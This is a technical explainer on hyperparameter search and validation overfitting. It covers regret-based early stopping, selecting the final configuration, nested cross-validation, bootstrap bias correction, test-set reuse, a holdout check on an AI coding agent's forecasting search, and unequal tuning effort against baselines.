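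| A few thousand examples, five fits per trial affordable | 5-fold cross-validation |
| Small tabular dataset, one fit per trial, tuning for ROC AUC | Holdout with a fresh split for every trial |
| Small dataset, one fit per trial, tuning for log loss | Holdout with one fixed split |
| Many thousands of validation examples | Holdout with one fixed split |

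## Deciding when to stop and which configuration to keep

Most teams fix the number of trials in advance and keep the configuration that scores best. Makarova and colleagues propose stopping the search once the improvement still possible is smaller than the error in the scores, and they justify this with a short inequality.

### What an imperfect search can cost

As before, f(λ) is the expected loss of configuration λ on new data and f̂(λ) is its validation loss. The incumbent after t trials is λ*ₜ. The configuration with the lowest f in the search space is λ_best, and the one with the lowest f̂ is λ_val. The statistical error ε is the largest difference between f̂ and f anywhere in the space. The remaining validation regret, rₜ = f̂(λ*ₜ) − f̂(λ_val), is how much lower the validation loss could still go.

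Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

f(λ*ₜ) − f(λ_best) = [f(λ*ₜ) − f̂(λ*ₜ)] + [f̂(λ*ₜ) − f̂(λ_val)] + [f̂(λ_val) − f̂(λ_best)] + [f̂(λ_best) − f(λ_best)]

The outer brackets each compare f with f̂ for a single configuration, so neither can exceed ε. The bracket f̂(λ*ₜ) − f̂(λ_val) is rₜ. The bracket f̂(λ_val) − f̂(λ_best) is zero or negative, because no configuration has a lower validation loss than λ_val. Therefore

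f(λ*ₜ) − f(λ_best) ≤ 2ε + rₜ

If ε is 1 point, cutting the regret from 3 points to half a point lowers the bound from 5 points to 2.5. Removing the last half point lowers it only to 2, after which more searching can't lower it.

The bound never rises as the search goes on, so it gives a reason to think that late trials are nearly useless, but not that they do harm. It also overstates the effect of noise. The outer brackets have opposite signs, so any luck that λ*ₜ and λ_best share cancels. In the running example, one score has a standard error of 1.6 points, but the difference in luck between two configurations has a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

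### The stopping rule, step by step

No one can observe rₜ or ε during a search, so the rule estimates both. With k-fold cross-validation it works like this:

1. Run 20 trials without checking anything, so that the surrogate has enough data for a sensible fit. Keep the k fold scores of each configuration as well as their average.
2. After each later trial, fit the surrogate to the better half of the trials so far. It gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for any configuration.
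3. For every configuration already tried, compute μ + √β σ, a pessimistic estimate of its validation loss. Take the lowest value.
4. Over the whole search space, find the lowest value of μ − √β σ, an optimistic estimate of what the search could still reach.
5. Subtract the optimistic value from the pessimistic one. If the surrogate's uncertainty is realistic, the difference is very probably at least as large as rₜ.
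6. Take the variance s² of the incumbent's fold scores and compute the threshold √((1/k + n_val/n_train) s²), where n_val and n_train are the numbers of validation and training examples in one fold.
7. Stop if the difference from step 5 is below the threshold.

β grows slowly with the number of trials and hyperparameters. With nine hyperparameters and 100 trials, the formula that Makarova and colleagues used gives a √β of about 2.4.

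Suppose a team uses 10 folds and the incumbent's fold scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each fold has one ninth as many validation examples as training examples, so the factor is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.21. The variance of the average is 0.21 × 4 = 0.84, and the threshold is its square root, about 0.9 points. After 60 trials, the pessimistic estimate of the error might be 19.0% and the optimistic one 17.3%. The difference of 1.7 points is above the threshold, so the search continues. After 110 trials, the estimates might be 18.8% and 18.0%. The difference of 0.8 points is below the threshold, so the search stops.

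Makarova and colleagues chose to use the better half of the trials in step 2 after comparing different fractions on one dataset. Using all trials gave a poor estimate of the regret. Using only the best 20% gave the closest estimate in the median case, but it also underestimated the regret most often, which would stop searches too early.

A single holdout split has no fold scores, so the team must set the threshold itself. Makarova and colleagues tried fixed thresholds for neural networks on four regression datasets, with 50 runs per dataset. With a threshold of 0.01, the rule stopped all 200 runs, and the true regret exceeded the threshold in 41 of them. With 0.0001, it stopped 112 runs, and the true regret exceeded the threshold in 12. The threshold also has to suit the scale of the errors. On the naval dataset, stopping at 0.01 roughly doubled the test error on average, whereas stopping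 at 0.0001 raised it by about 4%. For accuracy on a holdout split, a reasonable starting point for the threshold is the standard deviation of the difference in luck, √(d/n).

### What stopping early achieves

In their main test of the rule, Makarova and colleagues tuned nine hyperparameters of XGBoost and three of a random forest, which averages many separately grown decision trees. They used 19 tabular datasets of about 1,700 to 11,000 rows and scored each trial by 10-fold cross-validation. They then compared the test error at the stopping point with the test error after all 200 trials. The table gives averages over the datasets, and its last two columns show the rise in test error as a share of the larger of the two errors.

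| Stopping rule | Time saved, random forest | Time saved, XGBoost | Test loss, random forest | Test loss, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret below threshold, factor 0.21 | 32% | 14% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Regret below threshold, factor 0.5 | 58% | 22% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| No improvement in 50 trials | 50% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| No improvement in 30 trials | 69% | 67% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| No improvement in 10 trials | 84% | 84% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

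On a test error of 20%, a relative loss of 0.4% is less than a tenth of a percentage point, while a loss of 5.1% is about one point. Much of this difference comes from how early each rule stops. For the random forest, the regret rule with the looser threshold saved 58% of the time at a loss of 1.3%, and the simple rule of stopping after 50 trials without improvement saved 50% at a loss of 1.5%. The simple rule was therefore only slightly worse at similar savings. The advantage of the regret rule is that it adapts to the dataset, stopping early where little improvement remains to be found and continuing elsewhere.

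Every average in the table shows a higher test error at the stopping point than at the end of the search. Some individual searches showed the opposite, which Makarova and colleagues take as evidence of overfitting.

The earlier bell-curve model explains how both can be true. With a true spread of 1 point and 0.8 points of noise between configurations, the best-scoring of 25 random configurations has an expected true accuracy of 86.5%, rising to 87.2% for 250 configurations and 87.7% for 2,500. A particular search may well replace a better model with a worse one along the way, but on average a higher score still indicates a better model. The gains must eventually run out because a real search space, unlike a bell curve, has a best configuration. In the TabArena experiments they ran out after 500 to 750 random configurations.

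Schneider and colleagues tested the rule's effect on overtuning by comparing Nagler and colleagues' HEBO searches, which had 250 trials scored by ROC AUC with 5-fold cross-validation, to the same searches stopped early by the rule. Converting their coefficients to percentages gives 42% lower odds of any overtuning and, where it occurred, a 24% smaller relative size. They judge the benefit modest, partly because cross-validation and HEBO had already left little overtuning to remove. They also question the threshold, because no unbiased estimator exists for the variance of a cross-validation score.

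Only the final test error can show whether stopping gives a better model; lower overtuning doesn't prove it. In the 19-dataset experiment, early stopping made the test error slightly worse on average.

Schneider and colleagues describe an exception in a 2021 workshop version of Makarova's paper, where the test performance of an elastic net often declined during long searches on the same 19 datasets. They also cite Ishibashi and colleagues (2023), whose different stopping rule saved computing time but did not consistently prevent overtuning. The evidence supports stopping early to save compute, and a team can use some of the saved compute to choose the final configuration more carefully.

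### When the top score deserves to win

Returning the incumbent, the configuration with the best validation score, is a reasonable default. If every score has the same amount of independent noise, shrinking the scores toward their mean doesn't change their order, so the top scorer also has the highest expected accuracy. Another rule can do better only by using other information, such as the scores of similar configurations or results on different data.

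Lévesque's 2018 thesis compared several rules for choosing the final configuration by tuning support vector machines for classification error on 118 datasets. According to Schneider and colleagues, Lévesque found that test performance could get worse while validation performance improved. Choosing the configuration with the best surrogate mean gave better models than keeping the raw incumbent, and this gain came on top of the gain from reshuffling the splits. Choosing on a separate selection set gave worse models.

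### The best surrogate mean

The surrogate's mean μ(λ) combines a configuration's own score with the scores of its neighbours, so an isolated lucky score loses some of its lead. For example, suppose the average accuracy in a search is 85%, true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Configuration A scores 88.6% and has no close neighbours. Configuration B scores 88.2% and has two neighbours that each score 88.0%. If the true accuracies of B and its neighbours have a correlation of 0.95 with one another, μ is 87.2% for A and 87.5% for B. B is therefore the better choice, although A has the highest observed score.

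The rule needs no extra trials and takes a few lines of code in most Gaussian-process packages. It is safest to consider only configurations that the search has tried, since the mean at an untried point is only a prediction.

Ranking configurations by the surrogate's mean fails when the noise in neighbouring configurations' scores is correlated, as it is on a fixed split, because averaging doesn't remove noise they share. This may be why the rule worked well with reshuffling in Lévesque's experiments, since fresh splits make the noise more independent. The rule also makes no difference if the surrogate's noise variance is zero, because the mean then passes through every observed score. Optuna's default sampler, TPE, models the densities of good and bad trials instead of predicting scores, so it has no mean to rank by.

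Schneider and colleagues describe a related 2018 method by Nguyen and colleagues that makes the search favour configurations whose predicted score changes little when their hyperparameters change slightly. This steers the search away from narrow peaks, which are more likely to be due to luck, although a narrow peak can also be real.

### A second look at the finalists

Scores on a separate selection set contain none of the luck that the search has picked out, because the search doesn't use that set. But its examples must come from the validation data or the training data. If the team in the running example splits its 500 validation examples into 250 for the search and 250 for the final choice, both steps rely on noisier scores. Scoring every configuration on all 500 would use the same information better. If the team takes the examples from the training data instead, every model gets worse.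 The winner's score on the selection set is also still inflated, because the team chose the winner by that score.

Rescoring the top few configurations on fresh splits avoids setting data aside. ML-Plan, a tool that Schneider and colleagues mention, does something similar. It searches using part of the training data, then reshuffles the full training set once and re-evaluates the best candidates.

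By the earlier formulas, if the team rescored all 250 configurations with independent noise and averaged the two scores for each, the expected true accuracy of its choice would rise from 87.2% to about 87.45%. Rescoring only the top ten would pick the same winner roughly nine times in ten, so 10 extra trials bring most of the benefit of 250. The team should rank the finalists by the average of both scores, because the original score still contains information.

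Real fresh splits would help somewhat less, because they reuse the same examples and so can't remove the luck in which ones the team collected. They also help little after a search has converged, when the ten finalists may be nearly identical. It is better to pick finalists with noticeably different settings and to include the default configuration.

### Choosing a lower score on purpose

Ng's *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data* (1997) proposes that when the validation data are noisy and there are many candidates, a configuration with a higher validation error can be a better choice than the one with the lowest.

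For example, suppose people gave the wrong label to 40 of 500 validation documents. A perfect classifier disagrees with all 40 wrong labels, so its validation error is 8%. A configuration can score below 8% only by repeating some of the wrong labels, so any configuration that does must be imperfect. If the search tries enough configurations, a few will score below 8% by luck and rank above the perfect one. The argument for trusting the top score fails here because the noise in the score depends on the configuration's quality.

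Ng's method, LOOCVCV, estimates how far down the validation ranking to go when choosing a configuration. For different values of n, it estimates the error of the best of n candidates on unseen data. It does this without retraining, by repeatedly leaving out one validation example, picking the best candidate on the others and testing it on the example left out. If the estimated error is lowest for n = 50 in a search of 250 trials, then selecting from more than 50 candidates does more harm than good. The best of 50 typically ranks in the top 2% of candidates, so the method would keep roughly the fifth best of the 250.

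In Ng's experiments, which covered a single domain, LOOCVCV consistently beat picking the candidate with the lowest validation error. Schneider and colleagues note that it can be too cautious when there is little noise, sometimes doing worse than simpler rules. It also assumes that the candidates are independent draws, which restricts it to random search, and that the metric is an average over examples, which excludes ROC AUC. For a Bayesian search, the method is more useful as a warning about mislabelled validation data than as a procedure for choosing a configuration.

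### Averaging the best models

A team that can't tell which of five near-tied configurations is best can keep all five and average their predictions. The average depends less on luck in any one model, and it often beats a typical model among the five because different models make different mistakes.

Lacoste, Larochelle and colleagues, in *Agnostic Bayesian Learning of Ensembles*, build such a combination from holdout estimates of each model's performance, starting from a prior placed directly on performance. *Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization for Ensemble Learning* tunes the ensemble as a whole. It keeps a fixed number of members and in each trial changes the configuration of one, taking into account how that member works with the rest. On three search spaces, this beat both the best single model and a greedy ensemble, built from the models of an ordinary Bayesian search by repeatedly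 adding whichever one helps most.

Greedy ensemble selection is itself a search on the validation data. Adding ten members one at a time from a pool of 250 models requires about 2,500 further comparisons, though most of the scores are very similar. An equal average of the top few models requires almost no further selection. Its main drawback is that, after deployment, five models take about five times as much compute per prediction as one.

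### Penalties and withheld scores

A search can also be more cautious from the start if its objective favours familiar settings. In its simplest form, it minimises

f̂(λ) + c · D(λ, λ₀)

where λ₀ is the default configuration, D measures how far λ is from it and c sets how much better a distant configuration must score. This amounts to a prior belief that the default is good. The biomedical benchmark described earlier shows both sides of the bet. About a quarter of the tuned models lost to their defaults, but a strong penalty would have kept the support vector machine close to a bad default. The strength c is itself a setting, and choosing it on the same validation data brings the problem back.

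Penalising complexity is an older version of the idea. Schneider and colleagues cite work by Cawley and Talbot in which penalising classifiers' scale parameters improved performance on new data. They add that for many modern models, nobody can say which hyperparameter values make the model more complex. The common rule of keeping the simplest model within one standard error of the best score has the same difficulty, and a 2024 simulation study they cite found that this rule could badly distort predicted probabilities in small medical datasets.

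Cherian, Taube and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization*, penalise configurations for which the training and validation data pull the model's weights in different directions. This reduced error on new data in problems prone to overfitting. Their method uses gradient steps to tune thousands or even millions of hyperparameters. They note that tuning a single penalty strength doesn't overfit the validation data, because one number has too little capacity. Most Bayesian searches tune perhaps four to ten hyperparameters, which is much closer to the safe case of a single penalty.

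Giving the search less information can also limit overfitting. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism (2015), designed for competition leaderboards, releases a new score only when it is a statistically significant improvement on the previous best. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so entrants can't learn from small fluctuations. Later versions add random noise to the released scores.

Inside a Bayesian search, this would remove much of the information the surrogate needs. With 500 validation examples and a margin of 1.1 points, a real gain of half a point would go unreported, so the surrogate would be fitted to flat scores where the search most needs a direction. Cherian and colleagues warn that limiting access to the validation data can severely and needlessly reduce performance. The thresholdout experiment described earlier gave a milder result of the same kind. A tuning search also needs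 such protection less than a leaderboard does, because it can't choose individual predictions as a leaderboard entrant can.

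## Reporting the performance of the tuned model

A team can report the tuned model's score on examples that weren't used to choose its configuration. If it can't spare such examples, it can hold out different parts of the data in turn and repeat the whole search each time, or correct the winning configuration's validation score for selection bias. It shouldn't report that score uncorrected, because it is likely to be too high. In the running example, it averages 88.6% when the true accuracy is 87.2%.

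### Why a second cross-validation doesn't help

Cross-validating the winning configuration again on new folds of the same data does not give an unbiased estimate of its performance. Each model trains without the fold used to score it, but the team chose the hyperparameters using every example, including the ones in that fold.

Cawley and Talbot measured this bias on 13 benchmark datasets, using a classifier with only two hyperparameters. They compared 10-fold cross-validation after tuning once on all the data with 10-fold cross-validation that repeated the tuning inside every fold. Tuning once gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, and on 11 of them the difference was more than twice its standard error. The median difference was 0.2 percentage points and the largest was 1.2.

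They also examined a protocol that many published studies had used on these datasets. Each dataset comes with 100 divisions into training and test data (20 for two of them). Researchers tuned on the first five, took the median of each hyperparameter and used those values for every division. This lowered the error on 11 of the 13 datasets. Overlap between the five tuning sets and the test data wasn't the only cause, because the bias remained on synthetic data with no overlap. The median of five noisy choices is usually better than any one of them, so the protocol's results reflect a more stable tuning procedure than anyone could run on a single dataset.

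The bias was large enough to make one of three similar classifiers look better than the others. With fresh tuning on every division, their average ranks over the 13 datasets were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, effectively a tie. When Cawley and Talbot applied the median protocol to only one of them, its average rank became 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, a statistically significant difference. Applying the protocol to all three was also unfair, because it helped some classifiers more than others. It helped most when the tuning was noisiest, and so hid the poor results of tuning on five or fewer random splits.

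Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned classifiers on data with nothing to learn. They generated datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 random numbers per sample in place of gene measurements. Every classifier has a true error of 50% on such data. They tuned two classifiers by cross-validation and recorded the lowest cross-validation error. For both, this estimate was more than 20 points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

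The table compares some of the biased estimates with better ones. The last column gives the true error for the data without signal and, for the other data, the estimate with tuning repeated each time.

| Protocol | Data | Biased estimate of error | Better figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cross-validation error, nearest-centroid classifier | No signal | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Lowest cross-validation error, support vector machine | No signal | 41.7% | 50.0% |
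| Tune once, then cross-validate again | Breast cancer | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| Tune once, then cross-validate again | Thyroid disease | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Median of five tuned settings | Heart disease | 15.7% | 16.7% |

### An untouched test set

The simplest honest number comes from a test set that the team scores once, after it has fixed everything else. If the model gets a share p̂ of n test examples right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

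p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

A model that gets 435 of 500 test examples right has an accuracy of 87.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84.1% to 89.9%. If it gets 4,350 of 5,000 right, the interval narrows to 86.1% to 87.9%. The interval from the smaller test set includes the inflated validation score of 88.6%, and its standard error of 1.5 points is about as large as the bias that the test set removes. The test score is still the better one to report, because the validation score has similar noise and is also biased.

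The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that gets all 500 examples right would have an interval of zero width, whereas Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, gives 99.2% to 100%. For ROC AUC, which isn't an average over single examples, a team can resample the test examples with replacement many times, compute the AUC on each resample, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the values.

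The interval applies to one trained model on data like the test data. It doesn't cover variation between random seeds or repeated searches. A team that retrains on all its data before deployment, including the test examples, will usually get a slightly better model than the one it tested, so the stated accuracy will usually be a slight underestimate.

A test set uses up labelled examples, which is a serious drawback for small datasets. With 100 test examples, the interval would extend 6.6 points on either side of the estimate.

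### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses every example for testing once, by treating the whole search as part of training. With five folds it works like this:

1. Split all the data into five outer folds.
2. Set one outer fold aside and run the complete search on the other four, scoring each trial by cross-validation within those four folds.
3. Train a model on all four folds with the winning configuration, and score it once on the fold set aside.
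4. Do the same for each of the other outer folds and average the five scores.
5. Run the search once more on all the data and train the final model with its winner.

The five searches will often choose different configurations. This is acceptable because the average estimates the performance of the whole procedure, tuning and then training, and the final model is one product of that procedure. Every choice that depends on the data belongs inside step 2, including which input features to keep. In Bayesian optimisation, each outer fold also needs its own surrogate and an empty log, since a shared log would carry information from the test folds into the search.

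The number of model fits grows with the square of the number of folds. In *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) count KC + 1 fits to produce the final model with K folds and C configurations, and K((K − 1)C + 1) to estimate its performance, for a total of K²C + K + 1. The table gives these counts for 250 trials and adds a variant that needs fewer fits because it scores each trial on a single holdout split.

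| Scheme | Fits for the final model | Fits for the estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold tuning with no honest estimate | 1,251 | 0 | 1,251 |
| Nested, 5 folds | 1,251 | 5,005 | 6,256 |
| Nested, 10 folds | 2,501 | 22,510 | 25,011 |
| 5 outer folds, one holdout split inside | 251 | 1,255 | 1,506 |

In Varma and Simon's experiments, nested cross-validation removed the optimistic bias but slightly overestimated the error. On data with no signal, the average error estimate for the nearest-centroid classifier was 54.2%, against a true error of 50.0%. On data with ten informative genes, the estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, against 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both differences to training on 39 samples instead of 40.

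That can't explain the 54.2%, because with no signal the true error is 50% however much data the classifier has. A more likely cause is their outer loop, which left out one sample at a time. Removing one sample from a balanced set leaves its class in the minority, so a classifier that leans towards the more common class tends to misclassify the left-out sample. Tsamardinos and colleagues warn that leaving out single examples can give extremely misleading estimates, and recommend folds large enough to keep the class proportions of the full dataset.

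The nested cross-validation estimate becomes too optimistic if the team uses it to revise the tuning procedure. If the team responds to a disappointing estimate by widening the search space and rerunning everything until the number improves, it is using the outer folds as validation data.

### Correcting the score from the tuning log

Two methods estimate the inflation from results that a cross-validated search has already produced, without training any more models. The older one dates from 2009 and comes from Tibshirani and Tibshirani, in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-validation*. Let e_k(λ) be the error of configuration λ on fold k, λ* the overall winner, and λ_k the configuration with the lowest error on fold k alone. The estimated bias is

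(1/K) Σ [e_k(λ*) − e_k(λ_k)]

and the corrected error is the winner's cross-validation error plus this amount. On a cancer dataset with 4,718 gene measurements per patient, the lowest cross-validation error was 4.7% and the estimated bias 2.7 points, which gives 7.4%. The error on test patients was 8%.

The size of this correction depends on the number of folds, K. If all configurations are equally good, the noise in one fold's score is √K times the noise in the average over all folds, so the best score in a fold overstates performance by √K times as much as the winner's average score does. On average, the correction is therefore √K − 1 times the true bias, which is right with four folds but more than twice as large as it should be with ten.

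Tibshirani and Tibshirani's simulations partly match this calculation. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on 40 samples with no signal, the true bias was 7.0 points, and the correction was 14.7 points with ten folds and 9.4 with five. They attribute the excess to folds of only four samples, which may cause erratic results for highly non-linear classifiers. For a nearest-centroid classifier with ten folds, the correction was close to the true bias.

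The method fails with one example per fold. In a long search, some configuration will get almost any single example right, so the correction equals the winner's error, and adding it doubles the estimate. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that an error of 70% would become 140%. In their simulations with ten folds, the method corrected too little on datasets of 20 to 40 examples and too much on datasets of 60 or more, and they advise against using it.

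Their alternative is the bootstrap, which means drawing repeated samples with replacement from the data one already has. It needs a table with one row for each validation example and one column for each configuration, holding the prediction that the configuration made for that example when it was outside the training data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement. With 500 examples, about 316 different ones will appear, some of them several times, and about 184 won't.
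2. Find the configuration with the lowest error on the drawn rows.
3. Record that configuration's error on the rows that the draw missed.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and average the recorded errors.

Each round selects the best configuration on one part of the data and records its error on another. The average of these errors is the corrected estimate, and the range covering the middle 95% of them gives a confidence interval. With 250 configurations and 500 examples, the table has one entry for each pair, or 125,000 in total, so the correction takes far less computation than the search. The method also works with a single holdout split.

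Tsamardinos and colleagues ran simulations with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The winning configuration's uncorrected accuracy was up to 17 points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap estimate was lower than the nested one by 1.3 points on average and 3.4 at worst, so it is conservative. One reason is that the winner in each bootstrap round is chosen using fewer distinct examples than the real search had, which makes the choice slightly worse.

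They then tuned over 610 configurations on small samples from nine real datasets. The bootstrap and nested estimates both had low bias, and the bootstrap's bias was mostly conservative. The confidence intervals were too wide with 20 examples. With 500 examples, they were too low on two of the datasets, where most of the true scores lay above the upper end of the interval.

The compute saved can be used to choose a better model. Repeating cross-validation ten times with new partitions takes about as much compute as nested cross-validation with ten folds. Tsamardinos and colleagues found that, with 40 or more examples, repeated cross-validation with bootstrap correction chose better models than nested cross-validation on most of the datasets, because it used the extra fits to choose the model as well as to estimate its performance.

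Pooling predictions from different folds distorts ROC AUC if the models' scores are on different scales. Many tuning logs also keep only one score per trial, which isn't enough for the bootstrap.

The bootstrap has a more serious limit with Bayesian optimisation because it treats the list of configurations as fixed. That is true of a grid or a random search, but in Bayesian optimisation, scores on all the examples have influenced which configurations are in the table, so the rows that a draw misses aren't really new. In the census-data experiment described earlier, late proposals had an average gap of about 0.8 points before anyone picked a winner. Resampling the log can't reveal that part of the gap, but nested cross-validation can, because it runs a new search for each outer fold.

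### When the aim is only to choose a model

In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue that nested cross-validation is rarely worth the extra computation for choosing between algorithms. They compared 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets, splitting each in half six times. On one half, they chose an algorithm by its nested estimate and again by its best ordinary cross-validation score, then measured the accuracy of both choices on the other half. The nested choice was only slightly more accurate, and they consider the gain negligible for most applications.

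The method that takes less compute works as long as the bias is about the same for every algorithm. Nested cross-validation also doesn't improve the hyperparameters, since either way the final configuration comes from an ordinary search on all the data.

Wainer and Cawley's result doesn't justify reporting the ordinary score, which they call optimistic. It also holds only for algorithms with few hyperparameters. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) gives an example in which method A has one tuning parameter and a validation error of 0.10, while method B has five and an error of 0.06. B may still have the higher test error, because its longer search had more chances to find a low validation error by luck. Comparing a model tuned by a 250-trial Bayesian search with a lightly tuned linear model is much closer to this example than to Wainer and Cawley's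 experiment.

Their standard for a negligible gain was also fairly loose. They compared the gain with the gap between the nested estimate and the accuracy measured on the other half of the data. On a small dataset that gap could be several points, so a real gain could still count as irrelevant.

### Consulting the test set again

A team can evaluate models on the test set without harm as long as it doesn't use the scores to make decisions. If it uses them to choose which of five finalists to publish, for example, the test set becomes a second validation set. The best of the five test scores is then inflated by about 0.9 points with 500 examples, just as the best of five validation scores was in the running example.

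*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, the 2019 Kaggle study mentioned earlier, covered over one hundred competitions. Each had a reusable holdout set that determined a public ranking and a separate test set, used only once, that determined the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found little overfitting. One likely reason is that when models make similar mistakes, chance tends to raise or lower their scores by similar amounts. Another is that entrants wanted to win on the final test set and had nothing to gain from overfitting the public holdout set. A researcher who publishes the score from a reused test set does not have this incentive to avoid overfitting.

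Later evidence from well-known benchmarks supports the same conclusion. Fregonara and colleagues summarise studies that built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by imitating the original data collection. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models kept nearly the same order, and the researchers attribute most of the fall to differences between the old and new images, not to test-set reuse. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test data, reached the top ranks of public leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. Ordinary reuse of a test set therefore seems to leave rankings largely unchanged, but one entrant's deliberate tuning on it can distort them.

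Readers can judge the risk of overfitting only if the report describes the search. According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, a guide for medical researchers, reporting only the best of several models is misleading, and authors should state how many they built and evaluated. For a tuned model, that means giving the number of trials, the sizes of the validation and test sets, and how many times the researchers evaluated models on the test set before choosing the final one.

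### A holdout after an AI agent's search

AI coding agents make such records more important because they can rewrite the method between trials. The earlier limit on the gain from luck assumed a fixed list of possible configurations, and a search over programs has no short list like that. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a way to run such a search and then check its result.

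The agent's task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. It could edit only one script. A fixed program scored each version, the agent kept a change only if the score improved, and a log recorded every attempt. Shin ran three separate searches with 661 experiments in total, all scored on the same 65 forecast dates up to the end of 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, and scored each final script on it once.

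The table gives each method's typical forecast error (root mean squared error) as a fraction of the error from simply averaging the 23 forecasts, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Experiments | Search data | Holdout, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best six or fewer forecasters, from an earlier study | – | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| Agent, run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Agent, run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
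| Agent, run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

Run 2 cut the error by 49% on the search data but by only 19% on the holdout. Run 3 would have looked like a success from its search score alone, which was the second best, but it did worse than the simple average on the holdout.

The holdout has only 36 quarters, and none of the three runs differed significantly from the simple average on it, so the two apparent successes are also uncertain. Some of the lost advantage may come from changes in the economy, including those during the pandemic, rather than from overfitting. Shin also warns that the language model behind the agent may have learned about the holdout years during training. Keeping the holdout data out of the agent's files can't prevent that.

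## How the bias distorts comparisons with hand-tuned baselines

A claim that a tuned network beats a baseline depends on the difference between their scores. If luck has inflated both scores equally, the inflation cancels out. Usually the new method's score is inflated more, because the method has had hundreds of trials and the baseline only a handful. The extra trials also find better configurations. A network can therefore outscore an equally good baseline because its score is more inflated, because its hyperparameters were searched more thoroughly, or both.

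### Two hundred and fifty trials against five

In the running example, there are 500 validation examples, every configuration is 85% accurate, and the luck of any two configurations has a correlation of 0.75. If a team tunes a network for 250 trials and a baseline by hand for five, then by the earlier expected-maximum calculation the network's best validation score is 2.25 points too high on average and the baseline's is 0.93 points too high. The network therefore leads by about 1.3 points on average, even though the two are equally accurate.

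The network also wins in 98% of cases, because all 255 configurations have the same chance of getting the top score and 250 of them are networks. Networks and baselines may make less similar mistakes than two networks do. If the correlation between the methods is 0.6, the average lead is still 1.3 points, but the network wins only about nine times in ten.

Using ten times as much validation data cuts the Bayesian-optimised model's lead over the hand-tuned baseline to 0.4 points, and giving the baseline 25 trials instead of five cuts it to 0.7. Using a fresh split for every trial raises the lead to about 2.4 points because the noise in the configurations' validation scores is then less correlated.

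This first distortion is score inflation. An untouched test set removes it, because both chosen models would then score 85% on average.

### The lead that survives a fresh test set

Now suppose that configurations do differ, with a standard deviation of 1 point in true accuracy, and that the network and the baseline are still equally good, in the sense that a random configuration of either is 85% accurate on average. The earlier formulas give these expected results:

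| | Network, 250 trials | Baseline, 5 trials | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best validation score | 88.6% | 86.5% | 2.1 points |
| True accuracy of the chosen configuration | 87.2% | 85.9% | 1.3 points |
| Luck in the score | 1.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |

A fresh test set removes the 0.8 points of luck and leaves the 1.3 points of real advantage. (The match with the lead in the previous example is a coincidence.) The network's chosen model is better, so more test data will not remove this lead. But the baseline would also have reached 87.2% with 250 trials, so the lead comes from unequal tuning effort and is not evidence that either method is better.

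Whether unequal tuning effort counts as a bias depends on the question. A team choosing between two finished models can deploy the one with the higher test accuracy, regardless of how each was tuned. But if a paper credits the lead to a new architecture, the 1.3 points from unequal effort are as misleading as the points from luck.

### When the baseline has had the longer search

Both distortions can also favour the baseline. Researchers may have worked on a well-known method for years, comparing many versions on the same public test set, while a new method is tuned on a validation set and tested once. Under the running example's assumptions, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good versions would score about 0.6 points too high on a test set of 10,000 examples and 2.6 points too high on one of 500. Those years of work will also have produced real improvements that 250 trials of a new method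 may not match.

Researchers often tune on the same public data they use for testing. Fregonara and colleagues point out that organisers often withhold the official test labels, so researchers report results on the public validation set. This happens with ImageNet and with GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The released code for three well-known image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation set "test". The code for the language model RoBERTa keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reports its score on the same data.

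In their October 2026 study, Fregonara and colleagues tested how this affects rankings. They used the 40 model-dataset pairs described earlier (eight models on each of five benchmarks). For each pair, they ran 30 repetitions of 30 random-search trials, training 36,000 models in all. From each repetition, they picked one model by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then recorded the test accuracy of both.

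They ranked the eight models on each benchmark by the test accuracy of their validation-tuned versions. They then replaced one model's score with its test-tuned score and left the other seven unchanged. In 18 of the 40 cases, that model overtook at least one other. On a small task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, test tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 67.9% to 69.6%, moving it past two models at 68.4% and 68.5%.

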